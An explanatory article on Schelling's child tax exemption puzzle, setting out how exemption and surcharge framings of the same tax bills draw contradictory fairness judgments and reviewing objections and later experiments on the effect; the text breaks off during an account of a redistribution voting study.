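# Schelling's child tax exemption puzzle and moral judgments that change with the wording

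## The two questions Schelling asked and why the answers conflict

Schelling's child tax exemption puzzle is a classroom demonstration in which students give contradictory answers to two questions about the same tax policy. The American economist Thomas Schelling put the questions to his students at Harvard and wrote about them in 1981. Psychologists and economists have since retold the episode as an example of a framing effect, a change in people's judgments caused by a change of wording alone. Moral philosophers often treat moral intuitions as evidence. A moral intuition is a judgment that something is right, wrong, fair or unfair, made without reasoning from a stated principle. The puzzle matters to moral philosophy because no policy could satisfy both of the intuitions that Schelling's students had.

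The best-known version comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Matt Zwolinski summarises it in *Helping the Poor Is Not Intuitive*, a Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog post about the book. Schelling told his class that the tax code allows a standard exemption for each child, whatever the parents earn, and asked whether the exemption should be larger for the rich than for the poor. Almost all the students said no. He then pointed out that lawmakers could instead have started from, say, a family with two children and charged extra to families with fewer. He asked whether the childless poor should pay as large a surcharge as the childless rich, and the students again said no.

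Both answers sound decent because they favor the poor. The conflict between them appears only when someone tries to write down the taxes.

### Exemptions, surcharges and the choice of a baseline

In this puzzle, a child exemption is a reduction in the tax a household owes because it has a child. In tax law, an exemption is an amount of income left untaxed, and under a progressive tax the same exemption can save different households different amounts of tax. A progressive tax takes a larger share of a larger income, usually by applying higher rates to higher slices of it. *Framing and Taxation* (McCaffery and Baron, 2003) gives the American figures for 2002. A single person paid nothing on roughly the first $10,000, 15% on income from there to $35,000, 28% on the slice up to $75,000, and so on up to 38.6% on anything above $300,000. A child left about another $3,000 of the family's income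 untaxed, which saved $450 for a family with a top rate of 15% and $900 for a family with a top rate of 30%, although the law reduced the benefit over certain ranges of income. A "standard" exemption of income can therefore already cut the taxes of better-off families by more. The puzzle compares amounts of tax, so the exemption in it must be the $450 or the $900, not the $3,000.

A childless surcharge is an extra tax on households without children. Its critics call it a penalty, and supporters of exemptions sometimes call them bonuses.

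Whether a tax code contains an exemption or a surcharge depends on its baseline, the type of household whose tax serves as the starting point. According to FREE Policy Briefs' *When Fair Isn't Fair*, lawmakers first choose a baseline, then decide whether to reward or charge people who depart from it. A code that starts from the childless couple's tax subtracts something for parents, while one that starts from the tax of a couple with children adds something for everyone else. Shops that charge less for cash than for credit cards can likewise call the difference a cash discount or a card surcharge. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman write in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) that the credit card lobby is said to insist on calling it a discount.

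The exemption and the surcharge are two frames for one policy. McCaffery, a tax lawyer, and Baron, a psychologist, define a frame as "a purely rhetorical characterization of an underlying constant factual reality". For the child tax, that reality is the child difference, which is the tax a household would pay without a child minus the tax it would pay with one, at the same income.

### Four tax bills

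McCaffery and Baron wrote a set of tax bills for an experiment on the puzzle, and one combination of their figures shows the conflict. A poor couple earns $25,000 a year and a rich couple earns $100,000. Each has either two children or none, which makes four bills.

| | Poor couple | Rich couple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tax with two children | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| Tax without children | $4,000 | $33,000 |
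| Written with an exemption (baseline: no children) | $4,000 − $1,000 = $3,000 | $33,000 − $3,000 = $30,000 |
| Written with a surcharge (baseline: two children) | $3,000 + $1,000 = $4,000 | $30,000 + $3,000 = $33,000 |
| Child difference | $1,000 | $3,000 |

The tax is progressive under either description. Among couples with children, the poor pay 12% of their income and the rich pay 30%; among childless couples, the poor pay 16% and the rich 33%. Each couple owes the same amount under both descriptions, and the difference between couples with and without children remains $1,000 for the poor and $3,000 for the rich.

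The students' two answers conflict when applied to the same four tax bills. If the scheme is described as an exemption, the rich couple's tax cut for having children is three times the poor couple's, which the students objected to. If it is described as a surcharge, the childless rich couple pays $3,000 extra and the childless poor couple only $1,000, a gap the students would want.

Changing the amounts does not resolve the conflict. If the legislature lowers the childless rich couple's bill from $33,000 to $31,000, having children reduces the tax by $1,000 for rich and poor couples alike. This removes the objection that the rich get a larger exemption, but the childless poor now pay as large a surcharge as the childless rich, which the students had rejected. Raising the childless rich couple's bill by even one dollar would make their surcharge larger than the poor couple's, but it would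 also give the rich a larger exemption again.

The general proof takes two lines. Let *P* be the poor household's child difference and *R* the rich household's.

- "No" to a larger exemption for the rich means that *R* ≤ *P*.
- "No" to as large a surcharge for the poor means that *R* > *P*.

No pair of numbers meets both conditions. The proof relies only on the exemption and the surcharge being the same number for a household at a given income, so it holds whatever the incomes, the tax rates or the size of the sums.

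### Why "as large as" matters

The contradiction depends on the exact wording of the surcharge question. Suppose Schelling had asked whether the childless poor should pay a *larger* surcharge than the childless rich. Answering no would mean only that *P* ≤ *R*. Combined with *R* ≤ *P*, this gives *P* = *R*, which is consistent and means that a child changes every household's tax by the same amount. The adjusted bills, which differ by $1,000 for each couple, are an example. A person who favours this scheme can consistently reject both a larger exemption for the rich and a larger surcharge for the poor.

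Asked Schelling's question as Kahneman words it, the same person would have to say yes. The childless poor should pay as large a surcharge as the childless rich, because everyone's should be equal. That is the answer the students would not give. "As large as" closes off the compromise of equal amounts, so that a "no" commits the speaker to a larger surcharge on the rich. (Read literally, a "no" to *exactly* as large would also allow a larger surcharge on the poor, but nobody who objects on the poor's behalf has that in mind.)

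Retellings differ in how they word the surcharge question, so anyone using the answers as evidence has to check which wording a retelling uses. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 paper, the students rejected a larger exemption for the rich and favoured a larger "tax premium" on the childless rich than on the childless poor. The surcharge question is reversed here, and the "yes" answer gives *R* > *P* directly. McCaffery and Baron report a "no" to the "as large as" question, which is logically equivalent.

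FREE Policy Briefs gives a version it calls "somewhat simplified," in which the students choose among three options for each question. They tended to want the benefit for parents to be either larger for the poor family or equal, but they overwhelmingly wanted rich couples without children to pay a higher fee than poor ones. These answers conflict even for a student who chose equal benefits, because equal benefits and unequal fees cannot describe the same policy. In the brief's extreme cases, a tax code based only on the students' view of benefits would give a poor couple a good deal of money when their first child was born and a rich couple nothing. A code based only on their view of fees would spare the rich couple a large fee when the child was born and might leave the poor couple no better off.

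McCaffery and Baron named this pattern the Schelling effect: people want larger child bonuses for the poor than for the rich, and larger childless penalties for the rich than for the poor. Their definition is slightly stronger than the students' two refusals because it requires wanting the poor to receive more, not just objecting to the rich receiving more.

### What Schelling wanted to show

Schelling was an economist who often found puzzles in ordinary behaviour. His colleague Zeckhauser (1989) recalls in *Reflections on Thomas Schelling* that he joined Harvard's Kennedy School, which trains people for work in government, in 1969 and taught a graduate course there on the economics behind public policy. The tax example appeared in his article "Economic Reasoning and the Ethics of Policy", published in the magazine *The Public Interest* in 1981. An essay with the same opening, *Analytic Methods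 and the Ethics of Policy*, came out that year in a volume from the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. Schelling made the *Public Interest* article the first chapter of his 1984 book *Choice and Consequence*, and a German yearbook republished it in 2009.

Schelling's subject in *Choice and Consequence* is how economic reasoning can help or mislead people thinking about the ethics of a policy, not the psychology of wording. By the ethics of policy he means what people try to apply to issues in which they have no personal stake. Students suit this purpose rather well because they like to discuss rent control or welfare as though it didn't affect them. Schelling remarks that students who protest against higher tuition are reluctant to say they want to save their own money.

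The lesson Schelling describes at greatest length is about gasoline. His students always favour rationing it, on what they take to be ethical principles. He claims he can talk most of them out of this, though he never tries when he has only one class hour. He proposes instead to let the price rise until there is no shortage and to capture the increase with a tax. The students dislike this because it seems hard on the poor.

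Schelling then starts from the ration coupons and proposes letting people buy and sell them. The students object to this too, saying that the rich will burn more than their share of gasoline and that poverty will force the poor to sell. They eventually see that the poor, because they are poor, would like to be able to turn their coupons into money. Selling a coupon lets them put its value toward milk instead of gasoline.

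If gasoline costs $1.25 a gallon at the pump and a coupon for one gallon sells for 75 cents, the real price of a gallon is $2.00. Anyone who receives coupons for ten gallons from the government has received the equivalent of $7.50 in cash. Rationing with tradable coupons is therefore a tax of 75 cents a gallon combined with a payment to motorists, and the government could arrange both without printing any coupons. The remaining question is who should get the money. The students may prefer another way of distributing it, such as a rebate to the whole public.

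Schelling makes only a modest claim for this kind of exercise. Economics, he writes, "often helps diagnose misplaced identification of an ethical issue" by finding out what is happening. "It is not clarifying ethics; it is only clarifying economics." The students had attached their concern for the poor to rationing, when the concern was really about how much money poor people have. He treats rent control and minimum wages the same way, asking who gains and who loses before anyone decides what is fair.

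The child tax fits the method. Someone who objects to a large exemption for rich parents has attached a moral objection to a label, and converting the labels into money gives a single number for each household. But while the conversion in the gasoline lesson leads the students to a policy they can recognise as better by their own standards, here it leaves them to decide whether *R* should be larger than *P*, and they have already answered both yes and no.

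### The retellings by Appiah and Kahneman

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah brought the puzzle to a general readership in an article on fairness in politics; the blog post *A Fairness Paradox* (2008) reprints the passage. Appiah sets the scene at Harvard in the 1970s and admits to simplifying a bit. He turns the exemption into a credit, and the students are asked whether it would be fair to give poor parents a bigger credit than rich ones. They were inclined to think so, and agreed that a bigger credit for the rich would certainly be unfair. They also thought it fair for the childless rich to pay a bigger surcharge than the childless poor. The students thus judged a larger tax difference between rich people with and without children to be unfair as a credit but fair as a surcharge, though Appiah calls the two "the very same tax scheme". He finds this "a little disturbing" and describes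 it as a puzzle about how the students' ethical preferences can be turned around.

Kahneman draws a larger conclusion from the puzzle in chapter 34 of *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, where he compares Schelling's students with the participants in his own experiments with Tversky. In one experiment, participants read about an outbreak expected to kill 600 people. When one group read that a programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When another group read that 400 people would die for certain under the same programme, only 22% chose it.

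Kahneman argues that people have an immediate intuitive answer to any question about rich and poor, which is to favour the poor when in doubt. This rule seems simple and moral, but it leads to contradictory answers to the same problem when the wording changes. He holds that in both the tax puzzle and the outbreak problem, people had no underlying preference for the wording to distort. In a passage that Bleeding Heart Libertarians quotes, he concludes that "our moral intuitions are about descriptions, not about substance".

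## Checking whether the two questions are really the same

Kahneman's conclusion and the proof with the four tax bills both assume that the students judged one policy under two descriptions. In the retellings, though, the students answer without seeing any bills, so they have to fill in whatever the questions leave out. Their two refusals may be compatible if they imagined different taxes for each question, measured the exemption and the surcharge in different units, or took the word "surcharge" to convey more than an amount of money.

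### Which tax bills stay fixed

A tax difference between parents and childless people can encourage people to have children, and it can also move money between rich and poor. As incentives, the exemption and the surcharge are interchangeable. A couple deciding whether to have a child compares the tax it would owe with and without one, and a $3,000 difference is the same whichever bill the law treats as the default. FREE Policy Briefs makes only this claim when it calls the incentive "nominally equivalent under both mechanisms".

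Redistribution depends on a different comparison, between what each household pays and what it would have paid under a different law. A larger surcharge on the childless rich gives no money to rich parents, whose advantage over the childless rich grows only because the childless pay more. Someone who objects to giving rich parents a larger tax cut therefore need not object to the surcharge, and someone who wants to help the poor has a reason to favour it.

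Suppose there are four couples: one poor and one rich without children, and one poor and one rich with children. The legislature leaves the childless couples' tax bills at $4,000 for the poor couple and $33,000 for the rich couple, and has $4,000 of relief to divide between the two families with children. A person who favours the poor gives $3,000 to the poor family and $1,000 to the rich one. Now suppose the legislature instead leaves the parents' bills at $3,000 and $30,000 and has to raise $4,000 from the childless couples. The same person takes $1,000 from the poor couple and $3,000 from the rich couple.

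| | Poor, with children | Rich, with children | Poor, childless | Rich, childless | Total from the poor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan A: relief of $3,000 for the poor, $1,000 for the rich | $1,000 | $32,000 | $4,000 | $33,000 | $5,000 |
| Plan B: relief (or surcharge) of $1,000 for the poor, $3,000 for the rich | $3,000 | $30,000 | $4,000 | $33,000 | $7,000 |
| Plan C: surcharge of $3,000 for the poor, $1,000 for the rich | $3,000 | $30,000 | $6,000 | $31,000 | $9,000 |

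Plan B is the set of bills from the original puzzle. The person rejects it when handing out relief, because the alternative is plan A, and chooses it when raising money, because the alternative is plan C. The person has the same aim in both cases. All three plans raise $70,000, and anyone who wants the poor to pay less of it will rank A above B and B above C. That consistent ranking leads to both a larger exemption for the poor and a larger surcharge on the rich.

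At least one reader took the puzzle in roughly this way. In *Economics/Psychology of Taxation*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, a participant began both questions from bills of $1,000 for the poor and $20,000 for the rich. The participant took $500 off the poor bill and $200 off the rich one, then went back to the original bills, added a smaller surcharge for the poor than for the rich, and asked where the contradiction was. The two answers were consistent because they described different tax laws, one in which childless people pay the original bills and one in which parents do. Someone else in the thread noticed that the two laws would also raise different amounts of revenue. The person who had posted the puzzle replied by writing out a single law twice, with bills of $1,000 and $20,000 for the childless and $500 and $19,800 for parents. Under that law, being childless costs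 the poor man $500 and the rich woman $200, whether the difference is called an exemption or a surcharge.

So the objection succeeds against any version of the puzzle that doesn't specify every tax bill. Appiah's version is vulnerable to it because he asks the students to imagine a surcharge *instead of* a credit, which sounds like a proposal for a different law.

The objection does, however, limit what the answers can be evidence for. If we start from plan A and ask the surcharge question again, the parents' bills are $1,000 for the poor couple and $32,000 for the rich one, and the surcharge on the childless must raise $4,000. The person who favours the poor again takes $1,000 from the poor childless couple and $3,000 from the rich one. The childless couples' bills are now $2,000 and $35,000, and the two poor couples together pay only $3,000. The person welcomes both the move to plan A,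 where having a child changes a poor couple's tax more than a rich couple's, and the move to the new plan, where the reverse is true. This person has a view about how much the poor should pay, but that view does not settle how much a child should change anyone's tax.

The contradiction returns only if all four bills stay the same. Keeping the two child differences the same is not enough, because adding $500 to every bill would preserve both differences but make every household poorer. Florack and Sheffrin, writing about tax reform, explain that economists consider two taxes equivalent when they leave people with identical sets of choices. Here the choices are a household's bill with a child and its bill without one. If plan B is already the law and a speaker describes it first as an exemption and then as a surcharge, nobody gains or loses, so a person who wants the poor to pay less has no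 reason to prefer either description.

Jullien, in *All Frames Created Equal Are Not Identical*, uses the psychologist Deborah Frisch's distinction between strict and loose framing. Strict framing redescribes the same situation, while loose framing pairs different situations that economic theory counts as equivalent. The outbreak problem is strict, because 200 people live and 400 die under either wording. For one loose pair, Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether they would pay €10 for a theatre ticket after losing a €10 note, or after losing a €10 ticket they had already bought. People are €10 poorer in both cases, but they have lost different things. Schelling's questions are a case of strict framing only when the four tax bills are the same under both wordings.

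Some people resist even the strict version because childlessness seems to be the natural starting point. A participant in the message-board thread pointed out that nobody is born with two children. A couple will therefore usually experience the child difference as a fall in its tax, but this changes none of the four bills. The history of a law can matter more. If parents and childless couples pay the same tax today and the legislature is about to tax them differently, it makes a real difference whether the parents' bills fall or the childless couples' bills rise. McCaffery and Baron keep this issue separate from framing, which requires no change in the law.

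### Deductions, credits and shares of income

Even when people agree on the law, they can compare different quantities. The American child exemption was a deduction from taxable income, whereas a credit lowers the tax itself. A $3,000 deduction for a child therefore saves a rich family taxed at 30% $900, twice the $450 it saves a poor family taxed at 15%.

This opens another way out of the contradiction. Suppose a student understands "exemption" in its legal sense and thinks it should be $3,000 for everyone. She says no to a larger exemption for the rich. Without the deduction, the childless poor pay $450 more than poor parents, and the childless rich pay $900 more than rich parents, so she can also say no when asked whether the poor should pay as large a surcharge as the rich. Both answers are consistent with an ordinary tax law that sets the exemption at $3,000 for everyone.

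Some students who want a *larger* exemption for the poor are consistent too. A household's child difference is its top tax rate times its deduction, provided the deduction doesn't move its income into a lower bracket. If the poor family's rate is 15% and the rich family's is 30%, the poor family's deduction must be twice as large for both to save the same amount. A $5,000 deduction saves the poor family $750, while a $3,000 deduction saves the rich family $900. The rich therefore still have the larger child difference, and the childless rich still pay the larger surcharge.

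Few people answering on instinct would work this out, but their answers would be consistent either way. To make the two questions equivalent, the questioner has to use the same unit in both. Appiah did this by turning the exemption into a credit, and McCaffery and Baron by stating every bonus and surcharge in dollars. Kahneman's version uses the term "standard exemption", so the questions still differ for anyone who understands the term as a tax lawyer would.

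Real tax codes complicate the comparison further because they combine exemptions with credits. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Income Tax Treatment of the Family* describes the American rules for 2016. Each family member brought an exemption of $4,050, and each child under 17 also brought a credit of up to $1,000. For a married couple, the credit shrank by 5% of any income above $110,000, so a couple with one child lost it entirely at $130,000. The exemption for one child saved about $608 for a family in the 15% bracket and about $1,337 for a family in the 33% bracket. With the credit included, the family in the lower bracket saved more, about $1,608, because the other family earned too much to receive the credit. A family that owed no tax could collect the credit in cash only up to 15% of its income above $3,000, so the poorest families got nothing from it. Someone who looks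 only at the exemption and someone who looks only at the credit could both read this law correctly and still disagree about which families it favoured.

The child difference can also be measured as a share of income. In plan B it is $1,000 for the poor couple, or 4% of their $25,000 income, and $3,000 for the rich couple, or 3% of their $100,000 income. Someone who thinks of the exemption as a percentage and the surcharge in dollars can conclude that plan B gives the poor the larger exemption and the rich the larger surcharge, which is what Schelling's students wanted. The illusion disappears when both are measured in the same unit, since the poor also have the larger surcharge in percentages and the rich also have the larger exemption in dollars.

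The choice of unit is also partly a moral question. The Congressional Research Service describes a standard approach to fairness between families based on ability to pay. A larger family needs more income to live as well as a smaller one, so at the same income it should pay less tax. Suppose a couple with a child needs 25% more income to live as well as it would without one. Couples with a child and incomes of $25,000 and $100,000 then live like childless couples with $20,000 and $80,000. A legislature that wanted to leave the cost of the child untaxed would exempt $5,000 for the poor couple and $20,000 for the rich couple. Even with a single tax rate of 20%, having a child would lower the poor couple's tax by $1,000 and the rich couple's by $4,000.

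The service found that, by this standard, American law in 2016 taxed high-income families with children too heavily. Someone who accepts the standard has a principled reason to support the larger exemption that Schelling's students found so objectionable. This argument rests on comparing rich parents with rich childless couples, whereas the students were comparing rich parents with poor ones. Either comparison applies to the surcharge as much as to the exemption.

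### What listeners can infer from the wording

Two sentences can be true in exactly the same circumstances and still give a listener different information, because the listener can infer something from which one the speaker chose. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two frames *information equivalent* when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice of frame. They argue that a framing effect can show people to be irrational only if the frames are information equivalent, and that logical equivalence is not enough.

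Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain the idea with ground beef, which people rate more highly when it is described as "75% lean" than as "25% fat". The usual explanation is that "lean" has pleasanter associations. But a listener who hears "75% lean" may reasonably infer that this beef is leaner than typical ground beef, and one who hears "25% fat" may infer that it is fattier. The philosopher Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, discusses the same kind of explanation, in which paired descriptions convey different "reference point information".

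A listener could draw similar inferences from the tax questions. An exemption for children suggests that the typical taxpayer has none, and a surcharge on the childless suggests the opposite. The listener might also guess the law's purpose. An exemption sounds like help with the cost of raising children, and that help should go to the people who can least afford it. A surcharge sounds more like an attempt to change behaviour, and it may have to be larger for the rich, who would hardly notice $1,000.

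Much of this disappears when the listener can see all four bills and doesn't have to guess the law's starting point. Schelling also told his class that the starting point was optional, which gave the students little reason to read anything into it. The guess about purpose is harder to rule out, because a set of tax bills doesn't show why anyone adopted it. A questioner can address this by stating the purpose in both versions. If the students are told both times that the law is meant to help with the cost of children, and they still want the rich to have the smaller exemption and the larger surcharge, a guess about purpose can't explain the reversal.

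### Penalties as expressions of disapproval

A legislature's choice of words can also affect the message it sends. Lawmakers who pass a bonus for parents show support for raising children. If they pass a penalty for childlessness, they seem to reproach people without children, some of whom wanted children and could not have them. These labels are also used in political debate. As an example of complaints about "childless penalties", McCaffery and Baron cite Burkett's book *The Baby Boon* (2000), subtitled *How Family-Friendly America Cheats the Childless*.

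Jullien makes a related point about an example from Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler. One company cuts wages by 7% when there is no inflation, and another raises them by 5% when inflation is 12%. Workers lose about 7% of their purchasing power in both cases, but people tend to find the cut unfair and the raise acceptable. Jullien observes that announcing a cut and announcing a raise are different speech acts, so the two companies have not done quite the same thing.

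By giving rich parents a larger bonus, the state might seem to declare that it values their children more than poor children. A larger surcharge on the childless rich does not carry that insult, and sounds more like asking rich people to pay their share. Someone could therefore hold that plan B would be wrong to enact as an exemption but acceptable as a surcharge. That position is coherent even if the four tax bills are held fixed, because two laws that impose the same taxes can still differ in what lawmakers express by passing them.

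Anyone who holds this view must accept that a legislature could make an unfair tax law fair by renaming it, even if every household still paid the same amount. They are then judging the law's message, so they can't also cite that judgment as evidence about how much tax rich parents should pay. Dislike of the word "penalty" also explains less of the puzzle than it might seem to. If a penalty for childlessness is insulting, that is a reason to spare the rich and the poor alike, and it doesn't settle how the amount should vary with income. McCaffery and Baron treat the dislike of penalties as separate from the Schelling effect, and they used "surcharge" in their questions because the word is less loaded.

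They also suggest a simpler way the wording could affect people's answers. A "child bonus" seems to help parents and a "childless penalty" seems to hurt people without children, so each label draws attention to a different group. McCaffery and Baron's *Heuristics and Biases in Thinking about Tax* (2003) describes the isolation effect, a general tendency to focus on the most noticeable part of a problem and ignore the rest. A student subject to it would think about rich parents when the question mentions an exemption and about rich childless couples when it mentions a surcharge. Either way, the student would consider only two of the four bills, and showing all four would help only if the student used the other two.

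## Testing whether people's answers change with the wording

In retellings of Schelling's lesson, almost all the students gave both answers, but the retellings include no counts or tax bills, and we can't tell whether students were following one another or their teacher. Researchers who have since tested the puzzle made different choices about whether the same people should answer under both wordings, how much of the tax law to state, and whether to collect ratings or sums of money, which partly explains why their results differ.

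### Rating identical tax bills

McCaffery and Baron ran an experiment using the four tax bills. They paid 49 people $3 each to complete a web questionnaire of 32 screens, shown in random order. Half the screens concerned children and half concerned marriage. One surcharge screen gave the bills for a poor couple and a rich couple with two children, and the surcharge each would pay if childless, $1,000 for the poor couple and $3,000 for the rich one. The matching bonus screen gave the bills for childless couples and offered the same amounts as bonuses for having two children. Other screens used $2,000 for the poor couple or $6,000 for the rich one. Every set of four bills was described both ways, but participants had to add or subtract to work out two of the bills.

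On each screen, participants rated how the bonus or surcharge was divided between high and low incomes. The six possible answers ran from "much too much" for high incomes and much too little for low ones to the reverse, with no option for "about right". Participants also rated how fair the bonus or surcharge was overall. McCaffery and Baron scored the answers from −2.5 to 2.5 in steps of one. A positive score for the division means too much for high incomes, and 0.5 means "a little too much".

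| Average rating | One earner: surcharge | One earner: bonus | Two earners: surcharge | Two earners: bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Division between rich and poor, children | −0.65 | 0.35 | −0.18 | 0.36 |
| Division between rich and poor, marriage | −0.17 | 0.27 | −0.12 | 0.35 |
| Overall fairness, children | −0.74 | 0.01 | −0.36 | −0.10 |
| Overall fairness, marriage | −0.31 | −0.05 | −0.66 | −0.54 |

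On average, participants thought the surcharge took too little from the rich and the bonus gave them too much, although the sums were the same. The average ratings were small, and those for the bonus fell short of "a little too much". But for one-earner couples with children, changing the wording moved the rating by a full point. That is about as much as the 1.05-point difference between screens with $3,000 for the rich and $2,000 for the poor and screens with $6,000 and $1,000.

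On average, participants rated the bonus as fairer than the matching surcharge in all four comparisons. McCaffery and Baron call this penalty aversion, a preference for a policy described as a bonus over the same policy described as a penalty.

Participants varied more than the averages show. For one-earner couples with children, 19 of the 49 participants rated the bonus as too generous to the rich and the surcharge as too light on them, while one person did the opposite. For two-earner couples, the counts were 13 and 1. Most participants did not reverse in either direction (29 in the first case and 35 in the second), though some of them may have shifted their ratings without crossing the midpoint. The lopsided counts among those who did reverse leave little doubt about the direction of the effect.

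Every screen showed a larger sum for the rich couple than for the poor couple. A participant who found a $3,000 bonus too much for the rich might have wanted equal bonuses, or only a smaller gap. The ratings therefore show that people wanted to move the same gap in opposite directions depending on the wording, but not that they wanted the poor to get a larger bonus than the rich, which the definition of the Schelling effect requires.

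The instructions also told participants to imagine that there would be a bonus or surcharge and that "the only question is how it is allocated". A participant could read this as a request to leave the starting bills alone and divide only the bonus or surcharge, which would make the two answers consistent. Stating the bills makes that reading less natural, but it only partly answers this fixed-baseline objection. To answer it fully, a tester would have to ask people to compare complete sets of four final bills under each description.

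### Asking for sums of money

In 1994, Germany's family minister, Hannelore Rönsch, proposed raising child allowances and child benefit and funding the increases with a surcharge on childless couples and single people, called a "contribution to the future". The surcharge caused a public row, and *Framing Effects in Taxation* (Traub, 1999) recounts that it was the only part of the proposal to make the headlines. Rönsch gave up her candidacy for a second term that October.

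Traub surveyed 219 employees of North German firms. Each stated a fair tax for four kinds of household (childless single people, childless couples, and couples with one child or two) at five monthly incomes from 2,500 to 10,000 Deutschmarks. They answered once with the tax system described in terms of forgone gains and once in terms of losses, giving 40 answers each. According to McCaffery and Baron, Traub found that people preferred bonuses to surcharges and that their answers leaned towards their own interests, but he rejected Schelling's hypothesis.

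Traub's way of asking may explain the difference. The employees in his study stated the tax each household should pay, so they did not have to divide a named bonus or surcharge between rich and poor. The tax difference between households with and without children appears only when someone subtracts one answer from another. If people reverse their answers because they focus on the named sum, asking about whole tax bills should weaken the reversal. But the samples also differed, and the German employees may have remembered the dispute over the minister's plan, so the comparison can't show which factor was responsible.

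The way a person rates their taxes can conflict with the amount they call fair. In *Transparency diminishes framing-effects in voting on redistribution*, Paetzel, Lorenz and Tepe (2017) mention interviews with 221 German employees in which a third called their own taxes too high or far too high, then named fair taxes that were no lower. The unit people answer in also matters. In another experiment by McCaffery and Baron, 62 people filled in fair taxes for incomes of $25,000, $50,000, $100,000 and $200,000. With each doubling of income, the share they wanted taxed rose by 5.2 percentage points if they answered in percent and by 2.6 if they answered in dollars.

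Kuehnhanss and Heyndels (2018), in *All’s fair in taxation*, also collected amounts, but they asked directly for the difference between couples with and without a child. Their participants were elected local politicians in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, who help decide municipal budgets. According to their summary for FREE Policy Briefs, they invited 5,928 politicians to an online survey in spring 2016 and received 869 responses, 608 of them usable for the child question. Each politician saw one of two wordings, chosen at random. One group stated how much more a couple with a first child should receive from the state each month than a couple without children. The other stated how much less a couple without children should receive than a couple with a first child.

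| Couple's monthly net income | How much more with a first child | How much less without children |
| --- | --- | --- |
| €2,000 | €330 | €178 |
| €6,000 | €132 | €368 |

Here the wording did reverse whether the rich or the poor couple got more. The first group gave the poor couple two and a half times as much for a child as it gave the rich couple, while the second group gave the rich couple twice as much as the poor one. For couples on €4,000, the two groups' answers differed by only about €42 after Kuehnhanss and Heyndels adjusted for the politicians' characteristics.

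The second wording, called the tax frame, contains no tax, surcharge or penalty. Both groups were thinking about money that couples receive, so the reversal is hard to attribute to dislike of penalties or to the insult that a fine for childlessness might carry.

The fixed-baseline objection, however, fully applies here. The politicians saw no totals and were told to disregard how the state would fund the payments. One group could therefore have pictured a law in which the childless couples' payments were already fixed, and the other a law in which the parents' payments were.

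Kuehnhanss and Heyndels repeated the test with car tax, which is closer to the politicians' own powers because Flemish municipalities collect a surcharge on it. They asked how much less the owner of a car with a new environmental certificate should pay each year, or how much more the owner of a car without one should pay. They received 525 usable answers. For a €45,000 car, the average was €778 under the first wording and €1,333 under the second. From the cheapest class of car to the most expensive, the amount rose by about €150 under the first wording and about €908 under the second. The study therefore found a framing effect, since the wording changed how steeply the reward rose with wealth. It found only half of the Schelling effect, because neither wording led people to favour the owners of cheap cars.

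### What a comparison between groups can reveal

Each Flemish politician saw only one wording, so none of them contradicted themselves. Random assignment made the two groups comparable, so the wording caused the difference between their average answers. The averages alone are not enough to tell how many politicians would have answered differently under the other wording.

Results can sometimes show the minimum share of people whose answers would change with the wording, even when each person sees only one version. In *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) gave each of 173 Princeton undergraduates one wording of a tax question adapted from Schelling. The students decided whether the sum per child should be greater for the poor than for the rich (scored 1), equal (0) or smaller (−1). The average was 0.45 when the question described a benefit and −0.90 when it described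 a surcharge.

An average of −0.90 is possible only if at least 90% of the surcharge group wanted the rich to have the larger sum. In the benefit group, an average of 0.45 means that at most 27.5% wanted this, so at least 72.5% wanted the poor to have as much or more. If the two groups held similar views to begin with, these majorities must overlap, so at least 62.5% of such students, give or take sampling error, would favor the rich if they saw the surcharge first but would want the poor to have as much or more if they saw the benefit first.

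That is well above the 19 in 49 who reversed in McCaffery and Baron's experiment. The tasks differed, since the Princeton students chose among three plain options and the web participants rated particular sums. But the web participants also saw both wordings. *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm* (Wyszynski and Diederich, 2022) notes that framing effects are often smaller when the same people see both frames, and that researchers commonly attribute this to participants noticing the similarity and repeating their answer. *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs* (Aczel, Szollosi and Bago) describes how testers try to prevent this with filler questions or a delay. The random order of McCaffery and Baron's screens also helped prevent it.

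To find out whether people contradict themselves, a tester has to give the same people both wordings, even though some will adjust their answers to seem consistent. Giving each wording to a separate group better measures how people respond to it when they haven't seen the other. In *Heuristics and Biases in Thinking about Tax*, McCaffery and Baron say that they test the same people on both because they want to know whether inconsistencies exist and what they are like, not how common they are in a population.

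### Whether reflection or transparency helps

LeBoeuf and Shafir tested whether people who think harder give fewer conflicting answers, as they should if carelessness causes the conflict. They used seven framing problems, including the tax question, and asked half of their 365 students to write a brief reason for each choice. They also measured every student's "need for cognition", the tendency to engage in and enjoy thinking, with an 18-item questionnaire. Neither giving reasons nor need for cognition detectably changed the effect of the wording on the tax question. Across all seven problems, they ran 28 checks for whether extra thought changed the effect of the wording. Only one was statistically significant, and it showed that the wording had more influence on the students who gave reasons.

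In a second study, 292 students saw both versions of two problems, with other tasks in between. One was the outbreak problem. The other was a choice between two political candidates, where the wording changed which candidate stood for the status quo. The study did not include the tax question. In the outbreak problem, 79% of the students who scored high on need for cognition chose the same option both times, compared with 65% of the low scorers. In the candidate problem, the figures were 68% and 56%.

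The thoughtful students were no less influenced by the first wording they saw, but they were better at recognizing the second version and sticking to their earlier answer. If they had seen the versions in the other order, many would presumably have defended the opposite choice just as consistently. This kind of consistency is therefore weak evidence that someone's answer doesn't depend on the wording. It also may not last, since LeBoeuf and Shafir cite a study with a week between versions in which need for cognition no longer predicted consistency.

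Showing people the consequences has worked better, at least on a related problem. Paetzel and colleagues had 160 students in Oldenburg vote in groups of five on how much to redistribute unequal sums of money that determined their pay. Everyone paid the same tax rate and received an equal share of the proceeds, so choosing a tax rate also meant choosing a minimum income. For example, if the poorest member starts with 800 and the average is 1,700, a 50% tax leaves the poorest with 400 plus 850 from the proceeds. A vote for a 50% rate is therefore a vote for a minimum of 1,250.

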